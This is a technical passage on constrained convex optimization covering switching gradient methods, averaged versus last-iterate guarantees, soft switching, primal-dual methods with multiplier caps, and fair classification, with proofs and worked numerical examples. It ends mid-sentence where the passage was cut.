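Lan and Zhou weight each nearly feasible iterate by its step size. Their proof sums the loss gaps multiplied by the step sizes, so the guarantee applies to this weighted mean. It equals the plain mean when the steps are constant, but shrinking steps give the most weight to the early iterates, which tend to be the worst. Lan and Zhou therefore let the user start the average at a later step. In the run above, the starting point gets 47% of the weight, and starting the average at the second iterate moves the output from 0.83 to 1.03.

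Soft switching replaces the abrupt choice between f and g with a blend of their gradients near the limit, and it also gives iterates there less weight in the average. In the theorem of Upadhyay and colleagues, an iterate gets full weight if g(w_t) is at most ε/2, and the weight then falls linearly to zero at g(w_t) = ε. The iterate 1.15 has a constraint value of 0.15, so it gets half weight. (The table applies these weights to the iterates of ordinary switching; a soft method would have taken different steps.) The average therefore favours iterates with lower constraint values, but the proven tolerance doubles to 2DG/√T, so reaching the same ε takes four times as many steps. The theorem ties the width of the blending zone to ε. Upadhyay and colleagues found that a far wider zone worked well in their experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

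An older rule, from Boris Polyak's subgradient method, returns the nearly feasible iterate with the lowest loss. Any upper bound on the mean loss of the nearly feasible iterates also holds for this one, since the lowest loss can't exceed the mean. However, the rule requires computing the loss of every nearly feasible iterate, and on a large dataset each computation can take a full pass over the data. An algorithm that uses only random samples, such as Lan and Zhou's, can't determine with certainty which iterate is best. Averaging can also give a lower loss than Polyak's rule. If f(w) = |w|, the iterates −1 and 1 both have a loss of 1, but their average, 0, minimizes f.

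### Why the last iterate can fail

Primal-dual methods update the model and the multiplier together, moving w to lower the Lagrangian and λ to raise it. For f(w) = −w and g(w) = w − 1, taking both steps from the current point gives

w_{t+1} = w_t + η(1 − λ_t),

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(w_t − 1).

The solution is w = 1 with λ = 1. Suppose w starts above 1. The multiplier λ rises as long as the limit is violated, and once λ exceeds 1, w starts to fall. When w gets back to 1, λ is still well above 1, so w keeps falling. Then λ decreases until w starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats.

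The pair (w, λ) circles the solution and slowly spirals outwards. Its displacement from the solution is (w_t − 1, λ_t − 1), and the next step is η times (1 − λ_t, w_t − 1), which is always perpendicular to the displacement. By Pythagoras, the squared distance is therefore multiplied by 1 + η² at every step. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove this in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* for the same game with the solution shifted to the origin. *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* (2018) shows that the distance grows at every step for any step-size schedule.

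With η = 0.1 and a start at w = 1.5 and λ = 1, the distance from the solution grows from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.01⁵⁰, or about 0.82, after 100 steps. Since it stays below 1, λ never reaches zero, and the rule that multipliers can't be negative has no effect. The quality of the last iterate depends on when training stops. After 63 steps, about one full turn around the solution, w is 1.68 and violates the limit by 0.68. After 100 steps, w is 0.30, which is feasible, but the loss is 0.70 above f*.

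The average does much better. Every step adds η(w_t − 1), which is η times the constraint value, to the multiplier. Adding up all T steps and rearranging gives the mean constraint value exactly:

(1/T) Σ g(w_t) = (λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT).

The multiplier starts at most 0.5 from its optimal value and ends at most 0.82 from it, so the mean constraint value is at most 1.32/(0.1 × 100), or about 0.13. Because g is linear, this mean equals g(w̄), and the optimality gap is −g(w̄). In this run, the mean is about −0.04 after 100 steps, so w̄ is 0.96. After 63 steps, w̄ is within 0.001 of the solution, although the last iterate is 0.68 away.

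Whether the average comes close to meeting the limit depends on the step size. If η stays at 0.1, the iterates keep spiralling outward, and Gidel and colleagues prove that in the unrestricted game the average then diverges too. But with η = 1/√T, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of at most about 1.65, however long the run is, and the mean constraint value is at most about 1.32/√T. After ten thousand steps of size 0.01, the average is therefore within 0.013 of the limit, although the last iterate is about 0.82 from the solution, further away than at the start.

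Computing the new λ from the new w rather than the old w stops the outward spiral. Gidel and colleagues show that these alternating updates stay within a bounded region without converging, and that the error of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/t even with a fixed step size. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) also proves a rate of order 1/T for alternating updates, provided that a solution lies in the interior of the permitted region and the step size is small enough.

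Switching methods have no multiplier, but their iterates can still cross the tolerance repeatedly. With the step size in the theorem above, D/(G√T), one step on the loss can raise g by up to DG/√T, which is ε. An iterate that follows one within the tolerance can therefore violate the limit by up to 2ε. In the breast cancer experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues, single iterates exceeded the tolerance in 32 of 100 training rounds with hard switching, on average over three runs, and in about 8 with soft switching. The theorem for each method covers its averaged model, not these single iterates.

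In *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods*, Upadhyay and colleagues argue informally that plain switching can't converge in the last iterate, because a smoothed version of it tends to rotate like the circling example. Their experiment only partly supports this argument. On a random problem with ten parameters, the loss and constraint values oscillated near the limit, more strongly with sharper switching. Yet the last iterates of all the methods converged, much faster than the theorems guarantee for averages. The experiment used a single smooth problem and the best constant step size for each method, so plain switching may well do worse elsewhere.

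### Why people want the last iterate anyway

Averaging can spoil a model's structure. If one iterate uses only the first of three features and another only the second, their average uses both. Boob and Khalafi (2024), in *Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm with Last iterate Convergence Guarantees for Stochastic Convex Optimization*, give the example of an investment portfolio that should hold few assets. They also note that releasing only the last iterate of stochastic gradient training allows much stronger privacy guarantees for each person's data than releasing all the iterates.

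A parameter average needs only one extra copy of the model during training, because each new iterate can update a running mean. A mixture policy needs more memory, because the user has to store every policy in it. A thousand policies with ten million parameters each take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Averaging their parameters would save the space but lose the guarantee, since expected reward is not a concave function of the policy and Jensen's inequality no longer applies. According to Lu and colleagues, practitioners therefore tend to deploy the final policy without the guarantee.

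Early iterates also continue to affect the average after later ones have nearly met the limit. This happens when a dual gradient method is applied to the problem from the previous section, f(w) = (w − 2)² with g(w) = w − 1. Each step finds the w that minimises the Lagrangian for the current multiplier, then adjusts the multiplier in proportion to g(w). With a starting multiplier of λ = 0 and a step size of 1, the iterates are 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, so the violation halves each time. The tenth iterate exceeds the limit by 0.002, but the average of all ten exceeds it by 0.2, and half of that comes from the first iterate.

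### When the last iterate comes with a guarantee

The worst-case bounds for the dual gradient method are nevertheless better for the average. *Iteration complexity analysis of dual first order methods for conic convex programming* (Necoara and Patrascu, 2015) proves that after k steps the gap and the violation are of order 1/k for the average and 1/√k for the last iterate. Ignoring constants, this guarantees a tolerance of 0.01 after 100 steps for the average and 10,000 for the last iterate. But these are upper bounds, and Necoara and Patrascu report that in their experience the last iterate usually converges faster, as it does in the example above. With an accelerated version of the method, the orders improve to 1/k² for the average and 1/k for the last iterate.

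Their assumptions are fairly strict. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The constraints must be linear or of a related "conic" form, and a finite optimal multiplier must exist. Strong convexity rules out the circling example because it gives the Lagrangian exactly one minimiser for each λ, whereas with f(w) = −w the Lagrangian has no minimum unless λ is exactly 1. Each step also requires solving an unconstrained problem, so 100 steps may take a lot of computation.

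When the iterates do circle, one remedy is the extragradient method, which takes a trial step, computes the slopes there, and then goes back and uses those slopes for the real step. Gidel and colleagues show that in their game this multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴ per step, which is below 1 whenever η is between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the distance in the circling example falls from 0.5 to 0.30 in 100 steps instead of growing to 0.82. With η = 0.5, it falls below 0.0001.

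Such fast convergence doesn't hold uniformly over all problems. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate in Smooth Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) proves that for smooth problems the last iterate of the extragradient method converges at a rate of order 1/√T, whereas its average achieves 1/T, and that 1/√T is the best possible rate for the last iterate. The hard cases are games like the circling example, but with two variables that affect each other only weakly. The Lagrangian in that example equals (w − 1)(λ − 1) − 1. If the product is multiplied by a small number s, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of only about 1 − η²s² per step. With s = 1/(η√T), about 60% of the distance remains after T steps, and the remaining error in the Lagrangian is of order s, or 1/√T.

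Boob and Khalafi prove a guarantee for the last iterate on convex problems with kinks and noise. Their Aug-ConEx method adds a quadratic penalty on the violation to the Lagrangian, replaces the constraints with linear approximations, and takes its gradients at a point slightly ahead of the current one. After K steps, the last iterate's expected gap and expected violation are both of order 1/√K, the same order as the best guarantees for averages. If the loss is strongly convex, the order improves to 1/K. The theorem bounds the expected violation, not the expected value of g(w), so runs that end well inside the limit can't offset runs that end outside it.

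The theorem assumes that the loss and the constraints are convex, that an optimal multiplier exists, and that w stays in a bounded set that is easy to project onto. The gradients of the loss may be noisy, but the algorithm needs exact values and gradients of the constraints. A bank can compute these for a fixed dataset but not for all future customers. The recommended step sizes can also depend on the size of the optimal multiplier, which is normally unknown, although a Slater point gives an upper bound on it.

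The constants are also large. The guarantee for the switching method takes (DG/ε)² steps. The bound for Aug-ConEx multiplies 1/ε² by more than 50,000 and by constants for the size of the region, the kinks and the noise. Factors this large usually come from a cautious proof more than from the algorithm's actual behaviour, but they make the theorem a poor guide to how long to train.

In constrained reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy of an augmented Lagrangian method is an epsilon-solution. They study constrained Markov decision processes, which model problems like the warehouse robot's, where a state might be the robot's position. The problem is linear in the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state, even though it is not convex in the policy's action probabilities. The proof uses this hidden convexity.

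Like Aug-ConEx, the method adds a quadratic penalty for violations. In each round, it holds the multipliers fixed and improves the policy until the policy is nearly optimal for the penalised objective, then updates the multipliers. This takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, and round t needs up to about t² gradient evaluations, so the total is on the order of (1/ε²)³, or 1/ε⁶. Ignoring constants, that is a million evaluations for ε = 0.1 and a trillion for ε = 0.01.

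The result for policies that store a separate probability for every state and action assumes that each episode can start in any state. A warehouse robot that always starts at its charging dock doesn't meet this condition. Even when the condition holds, the bound on the work per round includes a factor of one over the square of the smallest starting probability. With 10,000 equally likely starting states, that factor is 100 million. The paper lists this dependence as a main limitation.

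Other last-iterate methods for such policies are much faster in theory. Lu and colleagues cite one that needs on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations and others whose computation grows only with log(1/ε), although the constants for one of these can be unbounded. They argue that these methods are hard to extend beyond small problems. Their own proof also covers log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a fixed set of features, if the features can represent the required policies closely enough.

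## How does the switching gradient method reach an epsilon-solution?

The switching gradient method takes a step to reduce the loss when the constraint is met or nearly met, and a step to reduce the constraint violation otherwise. It needs no multiplier and no projection onto the feasible set. Its guarantee is still as good as the best possible one for unconstrained nonsmooth problems, and the proof is short.

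The usual reference for the switching gradient method is Polyak (1967), *A general method for solving extremal problems*, a paper in Russian. *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods*, by Upadhyay and colleagues, instead credits Naum Shor, who worked on subgradient methods in the same period. Later authors kept the switching rule but changed the steps. *A switching proximal gradient method for constrained difference-of-convex optimization problems* (Liu, Zhang and Yang, 2026) lists CoMirror and adaptive mirror descent among the related methods. Both replace the ordinary distance between parameter settings with one suited to the problem.

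Lan and Zhou's cooperative stochastic approximation adapts the method to losses and constraints that are population averages, when the algorithm sees only random samples. With constant steps and a constraint whose values are known exactly, their bound on the expected gap and on the violation works out to about 5.7 × RG/√T, where R is the diameter of the region that w may occupy. For exact data, Upadhyay and colleagues prove a bound of DG/√T. Since D is at most R, this bound guarantees the same ε in at most 1/32 as many steps, but it doesn't cover noisy gradients.

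### The algorithm

Choose a tolerance ε, a step size η and a starting point w₁. Then, for t = 1, 2, …, T:

- if g(w_t) ≤ ε, take a loss step, w_{t+1} = w_t − ηu_t, where u_t is a subgradient of f at w_t;
- if g(w_t) > ε, take a constraint step, which has the same form but uses a subgradient of g.

Let A be the set of loss steps. The output w̄ is the plain mean of the w_t over A.

With several constraints, g is the largest of the constraint functions, and a constraint step uses a subgradient of the most violated one. If w must stay in a simple convex set such as a ball, the algorithm projects w onto that set after each step.

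In the problem from the earlier sections, f(w) = (w − 2)² and g(w) = w − 1. Suppose a run starts at w = 1.05, with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05. The loss has slope −1.9 there, so a loss step moves w to 1.145. This is above 1.1, the largest w within the tolerance, so a constraint step moves it back to 1.095. The next loss step moves w to about 1.186, and two constraint steps bring it back to 1.086. The run continues like this, and about 65% of its steps are constraint steps.

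### The proof

The proof follows the squared distance from the current model to w*. Expanding the square after one step gives

‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η u_t·(w_t − w*) + η²‖u_t‖².

The last term is at most η²G², because no subgradient is longer than the Lipschitz constant G. Convexity bounds the middle term. On a loss step,

u_t·(w_t − w*) ≥ f(w_t) − f*,

and on a constraint step,

u_t·(w_t − w*) ≥ g(w_t) − g(w*) ≥ g(w_t),

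where the last inequality holds because w* is feasible, so that g(w*) ≤ 0.

Write h_t for the quantity that each step tries to reduce, which is f(w_t) − f* on a loss step and g(w_t) on a constraint step. Both cases then give

2ηh_t ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² + η²G².

Now add this up over all T steps. Every distance cancels except the initial one, whose square is D², and the final one, which has a minus sign and can only help. Dividing by 2ηT leaves

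(1/T) Σ h_t ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

Increasing the step size η reduces the first term on the right but increases the second. Their sum is smallest when η = D/(G√T), which makes each term DG/(2√T). With ε = DG/√T, the mean of all the h_t is then at most ε.

The mean of h_t over all T steps is at most ε, but h_t = g(w_t) is greater than ε on every constraint step. The steps therefore cannot all be constraint steps, so A contains at least one step. Since every value outside A is above ε, the mean of h_t over A, which is the mean gap, must be at most ε.

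By Jensen's inequality, the loss gap of w̄ is at most that mean, so f(w̄) − f* ≤ ε. Every iterate in A has a constraint value of at most ε, so g(w̄) ≤ ε as well, and w̄ is an epsilon-solution.

### What the proof uses

The proof uses the convexity of f and g twice, to bound the middle term and to apply Jensen's inequality. It uses the Lipschitz constant only to bound the length of the subgradients. The algorithm also needs the exact value of g(w_t), since a noisy estimate would sometimes make it take the wrong kind of step.

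The proof needs w* to be feasible and at distance D from the start, but doesn't need it to have the lowest loss. The same argument therefore shows that the loss of w̄ is at most f(v) + ε for any feasible model v within distance D of the start. This means the guarantee makes sense even when no best model exists, for example because the loss keeps falling slowly as the parameters grow.

The switching gradient method requires neither a Lagrange multiplier nor a Slater point, so it can be used when a fairness metric must meet exact parity. For example, if a linear hiring model must give two groups equal average scores, the constraint |difference| ≤ 0 has no Slater point, but it is convex, so the method still returns a model whose averages differ by at most ε. The method also works for minimizing f(w) = w subject to g(w) = w² ≤ 0, where no multiplier exists.

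The user doesn't need to know D to choose the step size. The recommended value, D/(G√T), equals ε/G², which depends only on the tolerance and the Lipschitz constant. With that step size, the bound is at most ε for every T of at least (DG/ε)², so extra iterations preserve the guarantee. D determines when it is safe to stop, but it is the distance to an unknown point, so the user normally has to use an upper bound.

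If D = 10 and G = 1, then ε = 0.05 takes (10/0.05)² = 40,000 steps of size 0.05, and ε = 0.01 takes 1,000,000 steps of size 0.01. Halving or doubling the step size in the 40,000-step run raises the bound only from 0.05 to 0.0625. However, the proof that A isn't empty requires the threshold to be at least as large as the bound. With a threshold of 0.05, a step size of 0.025 therefore requires about 53,300 steps. No number of steps is enough with a step size of 0.1, because the term ηG²/2 is already 0.05 and the bound's other term is always positive.

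In *Switching Gradient Methods for Constrained Federated Optimization*, Upadhyay and colleagues extend the method to training on many devices, or clients, which each take E local steps before sending an update. Without compression, their tolerance is 2DG√E/√T, where T is the number of communication rounds. A single client that takes one step per round is running the ordinary method, for which a constant of 1 is enough, so the federated tolerance is twice as large as necessary in this case. In the example, the federated theorem would require 160,000 and 4,000,000 steps.

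The looser constant comes from terms that account for drift between a client's local model and the shared one. With one local step there is no drift, but the theorem keeps the terms. For larger E, the extra local work doesn't reduce the number of rounds the bound requires. Taking five local steps per round instead of one raises that number fivefold, so each client takes 25 times as many gradient steps.

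### Soft switching

Soft switching blends the two subgradients near the limit. Its weight on the constraint is

σ_t = min(1, max(0, 1 + β(g(w_t) − ε))),

and the step goes along σ_t times a subgradient of g plus (1 − σ_t) times a subgradient of f. The parameter β sets the width of the blending zone, which runs from g = ε − 1/β to g = ε. With β = 2/ε, the zone starts at ε/2. As β grows, the zone narrows and the rule approaches hard switching.

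In the same one-parameter problem with ε = 0.1, this means β = 20 and a zone from w = 1.05 to w = 1.1. The weighted gradients of f and g cancel inside this zone, at w ≈ 1.082. With small enough steps, the soft method settles there instead of oscillating. The violation is 0.082, which is within the tolerance.

The proof needs only a small change. Let h_t be the blend σ_t g(w_t) + (1 − σ_t)(f(w_t) − f*). Its mean is at most DG/√T, by the same calculation as before. The theorem of Upadhyay and colleagues sets ε to 2DG/√T, so this mean is at most ε/2. If β ≥ 2/ε, then g(w_t) is at least ε/2 wherever σ_t is positive, so each constraint term σ_t g(w_t) is at least σ_t ε/2. Subtracting these terms from the bound shows that the mean of f(w_t) − f*, weighted by 1 − σ_t, is at most ε/2.

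This result is slightly stronger than the theorem. The loss is within DG/√T of f*, as with hard switching, and only the constraint tolerance doubles. A sharper switch makes that increase smaller, because the same argument works with a constraint tolerance of DG/√T + 1/β.

Upadhyay and colleagues used a wider zone, with β = 1, in some experiments, and they conjecture that a β that stays fixed as ε shrinks might be enough. The one-parameter problem is a counterexample. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the blending zone starts at w = 0.1, far inside the feasible region, and the pulls of f and g balance at w ≈ 0.805. The loss there is 0.43 above f*, and this gap rises towards 0.64 as ε goes to zero. Longer training doesn't help, because the iterates, and hence their average, settle at the wrong point. A wide zone may still be useful in practice, but it acts like a stricter limit and reduces accuracy somewhat.

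### The breast cancer test

The federated paper compares hard and soft switching on a small Neyman–Pearson problem. The data cover 569 breast tumours, with 30 features for each. Upadhyay and colleagues split the data evenly among ten simulated clients and trained a linear classifier for 100 rounds, with five local passes per round. Each client sent only nine randomly chosen coordinates of its update. The limit on the constrained class's loss was 0.1. For soft switching, they set β = 50, which satisfies the theorem's requirement that β be at least 20.

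Over three random seeds, the number of violating rounds had a mean of 32.00 and a standard deviation of 8.49 with hard switching, and a mean of 7.67 and a standard deviation of 2.62 with soft switching. Since the counts are whole numbers, the soft runs must have had 4, 9 and 10 violating rounds, and the hard runs either 26, 26 and 44 or 20, 38 and 38. Every soft run therefore had at most half as many violating rounds as any hard run.

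The difference is large, but three runs per method are weak evidence. If both rules were equally good and the runs were independent, all three soft-switching runs would still beat all three runs of the other rule one time in twenty. The test also covers only one dataset, one tolerance and one value of β.

A more serious problem is that soft switching with β = 50 starts to respond to the constraint at 0.08, while hard switching ignores it up to 0.1. Some of the improvement may come from this lower threshold. Hard switching with a threshold of 0.08 or 0.09 would probably also have fewer rounds above 0.1, but the comparison doesn't include it.

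The counts describe single iterates, not the averaged model, so they matter most when someone uses the model during training or plans to deploy the last iterate. In the group's 2026 follow-up on noisy constraints, Upadhyay and colleagues return to the hard rule and try to improve the estimate of g that triggers the switch.

### Strong convexity: from 1/ε² to 1/ε

The method needs on the order of 1/ε steps, instead of 1/ε², if f and g both curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount μ > 0. Lan and Zhou prove a tolerance of 8G²/(μT) for this case when both functions have the same constants and distance is Euclidean. They describe the result as new even for problems without noise.

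The proof is a variation on the one above. Strong convexity adds (μ/2)‖w_t − w*‖² to the lower bound on u_t·(w_t − w*), so each step also shrinks the squared distance by a factor of 1 − ημ. Let the steps decrease as η_t = 2/(μ(t + 1)), and multiply the inequality for step t by t. The distances again cancel when added up, and this time even the initial one disappears, because its coefficient is zero. What remains is

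Σ t·h_t ≤ G²T/μ.

The weights 1, 2, …, T add up to T(T + 1)/2, so the weighted mean of the h_t is at most 2G²/(μ(T + 1)). With ε set to this value, the earlier argument about A still holds when weighted means replace plain ones. The output is the average over A in which iterate t has weight t.

This gives a constant of 2, compared with 8 in Lan and Zhou, at least for exact data. The resulting bound equals the one that *Lectures on optimization* gives for the projected subgradient method on strongly convex losses. The book also gives a lower bound of order G²/(μT) for first-order methods when there are more parameters than steps, so only the constant could still improve.

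If G = 1 and μ = 0.1, a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 2,000 steps, compared with 1,000,000 in the earlier example. D no longer matters, but the user has to know μ to choose the step sizes.

The constraint function g must also be strongly convex. Many engineers routinely make the loss strongly convex by adding a small multiple of ‖w‖² to discourage large parameters, but adding the same term to the constraint changes the requirement. For instance, a linear model's gap in average scores is convex but not strongly convex. Adding (μ/2)‖w‖² to it makes the limit stricter for models with large parameters, so the best model under the original limit may no longer be feasible.

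### Smoothness brings no clear gain

Without a constraint, plain gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε² steps for convex functions with kinks but only 1/ε for smooth ones. Upadhyay and colleagues asked whether switching benefits in the same way. When f and g are convex and their gradients have Lipschitz constant L, they prove a tolerance of

ε = 2LD²/T + √(8LD²Δ/T).

Here Δ is the larger of f(w*) − min f and g(w*) − min g, which measure how far w* is from minimising each function separately. The first term in the formula for ε shrinks at the faster rate, but the second keeps the old 1/√T rate unless Δ is zero. For f(w) = (w − 2)² and g(w) = w² − 1, starting at w = 0, the formula becomes 4/T + 4/√T. After 10,000 steps it gives 0.0404, of which 0.04 comes from the second term.

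The bouncing run shows where the second term comes from. In an unconstrained smooth problem, the slope approaches zero near the minimum, so the steps shrink even if η is fixed. In the constrained run, the loss still has a slope of −1.8 at w = 1.1, and the constraint has a slope of 1. These slopes cancel only in a weighted sum, but each step uses just one of them, so the steps don't shrink. The user has to make η small to limit the bouncing, and the method then needs more steps to cover the initial distance.

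Upadhyay and colleagues informally compare the switching method to stochastic gradient descent, which follows noisy gradients. Near the solution, the method behaves roughly as if it chose a constraint step with probability λ*/(1 + λ*) and a loss step otherwise. The proportion of constraint steps therefore reflects the multiplier λ*, even though the algorithm doesn't compute it. In the run above, the multiplier that balances the two slopes is about 1.85, so the formula gives 1.85/2.85, or about 65% constraint steps.

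An upper bound on the number of steps doesn't prove that the method needs that many, so Upadhyay and colleagues give two arguments that the slow rate is inherent. In one, they treat switching as approximately gradient descent on f(w) + ρ max(0, g(w) − ε) with a large penalty ρ. That function has a kink at g = ε even if f and g are smooth, and minimizing a function with kinks generally takes on the order of 1/ε² steps. But that general lower bound applies to the worst-case function with kinks, and a penalized function built from two smooth ones may be easier to minimize.

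Upadhyay and colleagues also analyze the limit of infinitely small steps, where the iterates follow a continuous path. Its velocity is minus the gradient of f on one side of the boundary g = ε and minus the gradient of g on the other. The velocity jumps at the boundary, so the standard theorem that such a path exists doesn't apply. To get a well-behaved path, they blend the two gradients smoothly and examine the matrix of derivatives of the blended velocity. This matrix is symmetric for ordinary gradient descent, whose path doesn't rotate, but here it has an asymmetric part wherever the gradients of f and g aren't parallel. That part can make the path rotate, and it grows near the boundary and as the switch gets sharper. Plain steps work poorly when the path rotates, as in the circling primal-dual example.

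The jump seems to explain more than the rotation does. If a multiplier exists and the limit binds, the gradients of f and g are parallel at w*, so the asymmetric part vanishes at the point where the method should converge. Rotation is also impossible with only one parameter, yet the one-parameter run above still bounces. Users may not see the 1/√T rate in practice. On the random ten-parameter problem that Upadhyay and colleagues tested, the loss of plain switching improved roughly as t^(−1.8), according to a fitted curve.

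Their proposed remedy is an "optimistic" update, which uses the blended direction at the next point instead of the current one:

w_{t+1} = w_t − ηF(w_{t+1}),

where F is the soft-switching direction. Since w_{t+1} appears on both sides, each step requires solving an equation. If the equation has a solution at every step, the method reaches ε = D²/(ηT) for any fixed η, which means on the order of 1/ε steps. The blending is essential. With a hard switch, w = 1.09 and η = 0.05 in the example, using the slope of f would lead to 1.17, where the rule demands a constraint step. Using the slope of g would lead to 1.04, where it demands a loss step. So the equation has no solution.

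With soft switching, the equation is guaranteed to have a solution if η is at most 1/(2L + 2G²β). But the theorem sets β = 2/ε, so for small ε the permitted step is only about ε/(4G²), and the number of steps returns to order 1/ε². Upadhyay and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because a constant β would preserve the faster rate. However, a constant β does not work in general, because the optimistic update stops at the same wrong point in the counterexample above. Their simpler variants avoid the equation by minimising f, g or a fixed blend of the two, plus a penalty on the distance moved, but these also have guarantees of order 1/ε².

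The slow rate comes from the switching method, not from smooth constrained problems themselves, since Zhang and Lan's method solves those in order 1/√ε gradient evaluations. Liu and colleagues find a similar pattern when f and all the constraints are strongly convex. They allow each function to be the sum of a smooth part and a simple part with kinks, such as a sum of absolute values. Each step uses either the loss or the most violated constraint, following the gradient of its smooth part and then correcting for the kinks. They prove that the iterates stay within a fixed ball, so the functions need no global Lipschitz constant, which even a quadratic lacks. The method takes on the order of 1/ε steps, as for strongly convex functions with kinks, whereas gradient descent on a smooth, strongly convex loss without constraints takes only on the order of log(1/ε).

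## What do primal-dual and penalty methods guarantee?

Primal-dual methods adjust the price λ of the constraint while they train the model. The simplest version moves downhill in w and uphill in λ on the Lagrangian f(w) + λg(w):

w_{t+1} = w_t − η(u_t + λ_t v_t),

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + κ g(w_t).

Here u_t and v_t are subgradients of f and g at w_t, and η and κ are step sizes. After each step, the method projects w onto a simple bounded region, such as a ball, and λ onto the interval [0, B]. λ starts at zero, and the output w̄ is the average of the iterates. Yu and Neely (2016) describe this scheme, also called the Arrow-Hurwicz-Uzawa method, in *A Primal-Dual Type Algorithm with the O(1/t) Convergence Rate*, and require B to be larger than the optimal multiplier λ*.

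### One inequality for both tolerances

The proof resembles the one for switching, but it follows two squared distances. One is the distance of w_t from w*, and the other is the distance of λ_t from some fixed λ between 0 and B. Expanding the first after one step gives

2η(f(w_t) + λ_t g(w_t) − f*) ≤ ‖w_t − w*‖² − ‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² + η²G²(1 + B)².

The left-hand side comes from convexity and from g(w*) ≤ 0. The last term appears because u_t + λ_t v_t is at most G + BG long. If |g| is at most C in the region, the second distance gives

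2κ(λ − λ_t) g(w_t) ≤ (λ_t − λ)² − (λ_{t+1} − λ)² + κ²C².

Divide the first inequality by 2η and the second by 2κ, then add them. The terms with λ_t g(w_t) cancel, which leaves f(w_t) + λg(w_t) − f* on the left. Now average over all T steps and apply Jensen's inequality. With η = D/(G(1 + B)√T) and κ = B/(C√T), the result is

f(w̄) + λ g(w̄) − f* ≤ R, where R = (DG(1 + B) + BC)/√T,

for every λ from 0 to B.

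Setting λ = 0 shows that the optimality gap is at most R. If w̄ breaks the limit, setting λ = B gives f(w̄) − f* + B g(w̄) ≤ R. The loss can't be lower than f* by more than λ* times the violation, so (B − λ*) g(w̄) ≤ R, and

violation ≤ R/(B − λ*).

B must exceed λ* because the capped method minimises f(w) + B max(0, g(w)), where the second term is the largest value of λg(w) for λ in [0, B]. If B is too small, the minimiser of this sum violates the limit. For example, λ* = 2 when f(w) = (w − 2)² and g(w) = w − 1. With B = 1, the sum is lowest at w = 1.5, so the violation approaches 0.5 however long training lasts. With B = 2, the minimiser is w = 1, which meets the limit, but the sum is so flat there that a point where it is within 0.01 of its minimum can violate the limit by 0.1. With B = 3, any point where the sum is within 0.01 of its minimum violates the limit by less than 0.01.

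### Choosing the cap

A Slater point gives a safe cap because, as shown earlier, λ* is at most (f(w_s) − f*)/s. The user rarely knows f*, but if the loss always lies between −F and F, this bound is at most 2F/s. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) gives the bound in this form.

The same bound works in constrained reinforcement learning. The problem isn't convex in the policy, but a Slater point still guarantees that the best Lagrangian bound equals the best permitted reward, as *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) notes. Suppose the best permitted policy for the warehouse robot makes 100 deliveries per shift, while a parked robot makes none and stays two collisions below the limit. Then λ* is at most 100/2 = 50 deliveries per collision. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary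 Objectives and Constraints* (2022) bounds the violation for caps of at least 2λ*, so a cap of 100 is enough here. For any such cap B, the difference B − λ* is at least B/2, so the violation is at most 2R/B, which doesn't include the unknown λ*.

A steep constraint also keeps λ* small. If w* lies inside the simple region, a subgradient of f and λ* times a subgradient of g sum to zero there, so λ* is the length of the first subgradient divided by the length of the second. If no subgradient of g at the limit is shorter than σ, then λ* ≤ G/σ. *Randomized Feasibility Methods for Constrained Optimization with Adaptive Step Sizes* (2026) uses a similar condition, the strong Slater condition, to connect the multipliers of the projection problem to the error bound, which limits how far a point with a given violation can be from the feasible set.

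A cap that is far too high is safe but slow, because R grows with B. Suppose λ* = 2.5, as for the bank, and set DG and C to 1. The bank's Slater bound was 20, so a cautious engineer might double it and use B = 40.

| Cap B | Bound on the gap | Bound on the violation | Steps for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8/√T | 8/√T | 640,000 |
| 5 | 11/√T | 4.4/√T | 1,210,000 |
| 40 | 81/√T | 2.2/√T | 65,610,000 |

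When both tolerances are equal, B = λ* + 1 gives the best guarantee. Zhang and Lan prove a more general version of this trade-off. If a suitable measure of error is at most ε for all multipliers up to λ* + r, then the gap is at most ε and the violation is at most ε/r. The bound for switching is DG/√T, so switching needs 10,000 steps here.

The cap can also be hard to compute. *Distributed saddle-point subgradient algorithms* (2015) notes that it depends on global information, which is a problem when the data and constraints are spread over many devices. Xu (2018), in *Primal-Dual Stochastic Gradient Method for Convex Programs with Many Functional Constraints*, says that a valid bound on the multipliers is generally hard to estimate, and proves that the multipliers stay bounded in expectation without a cap.

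Metel and Takeda's method requires no cap, Lipschitz constant or bounded region. It rescales every subgradient of the Lagrangian to length one, and they prove that the pair (w, λ) never gets more than one unit further from the solution than it was at the start. The drawback is a large constant. If D = 1, λ* = 2.5, no slope exceeds 1 and λ starts at zero, their bounds are about 64/√T for the gap and 430/√T for the violation.

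### Fair classification as a game

Agarwal and colleagues apply the primal-dual idea to randomised classifiers. Their demographic parity constraints compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate, using one inequality for rates that are too high and another for rates that are too low. Two groups therefore need four constraints, each with its own multiplier. For a mixture of classifiers Q, the Lagrangian is Q's error plus the sum of each multiplier times the amount by which Q exceeds the corresponding limit. The classifier player chooses Q to minimise the Lagrangian, and the multiplier player chooses non-negative multipliers that total at most B to maximise it.

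Each round of the algorithm has five steps:

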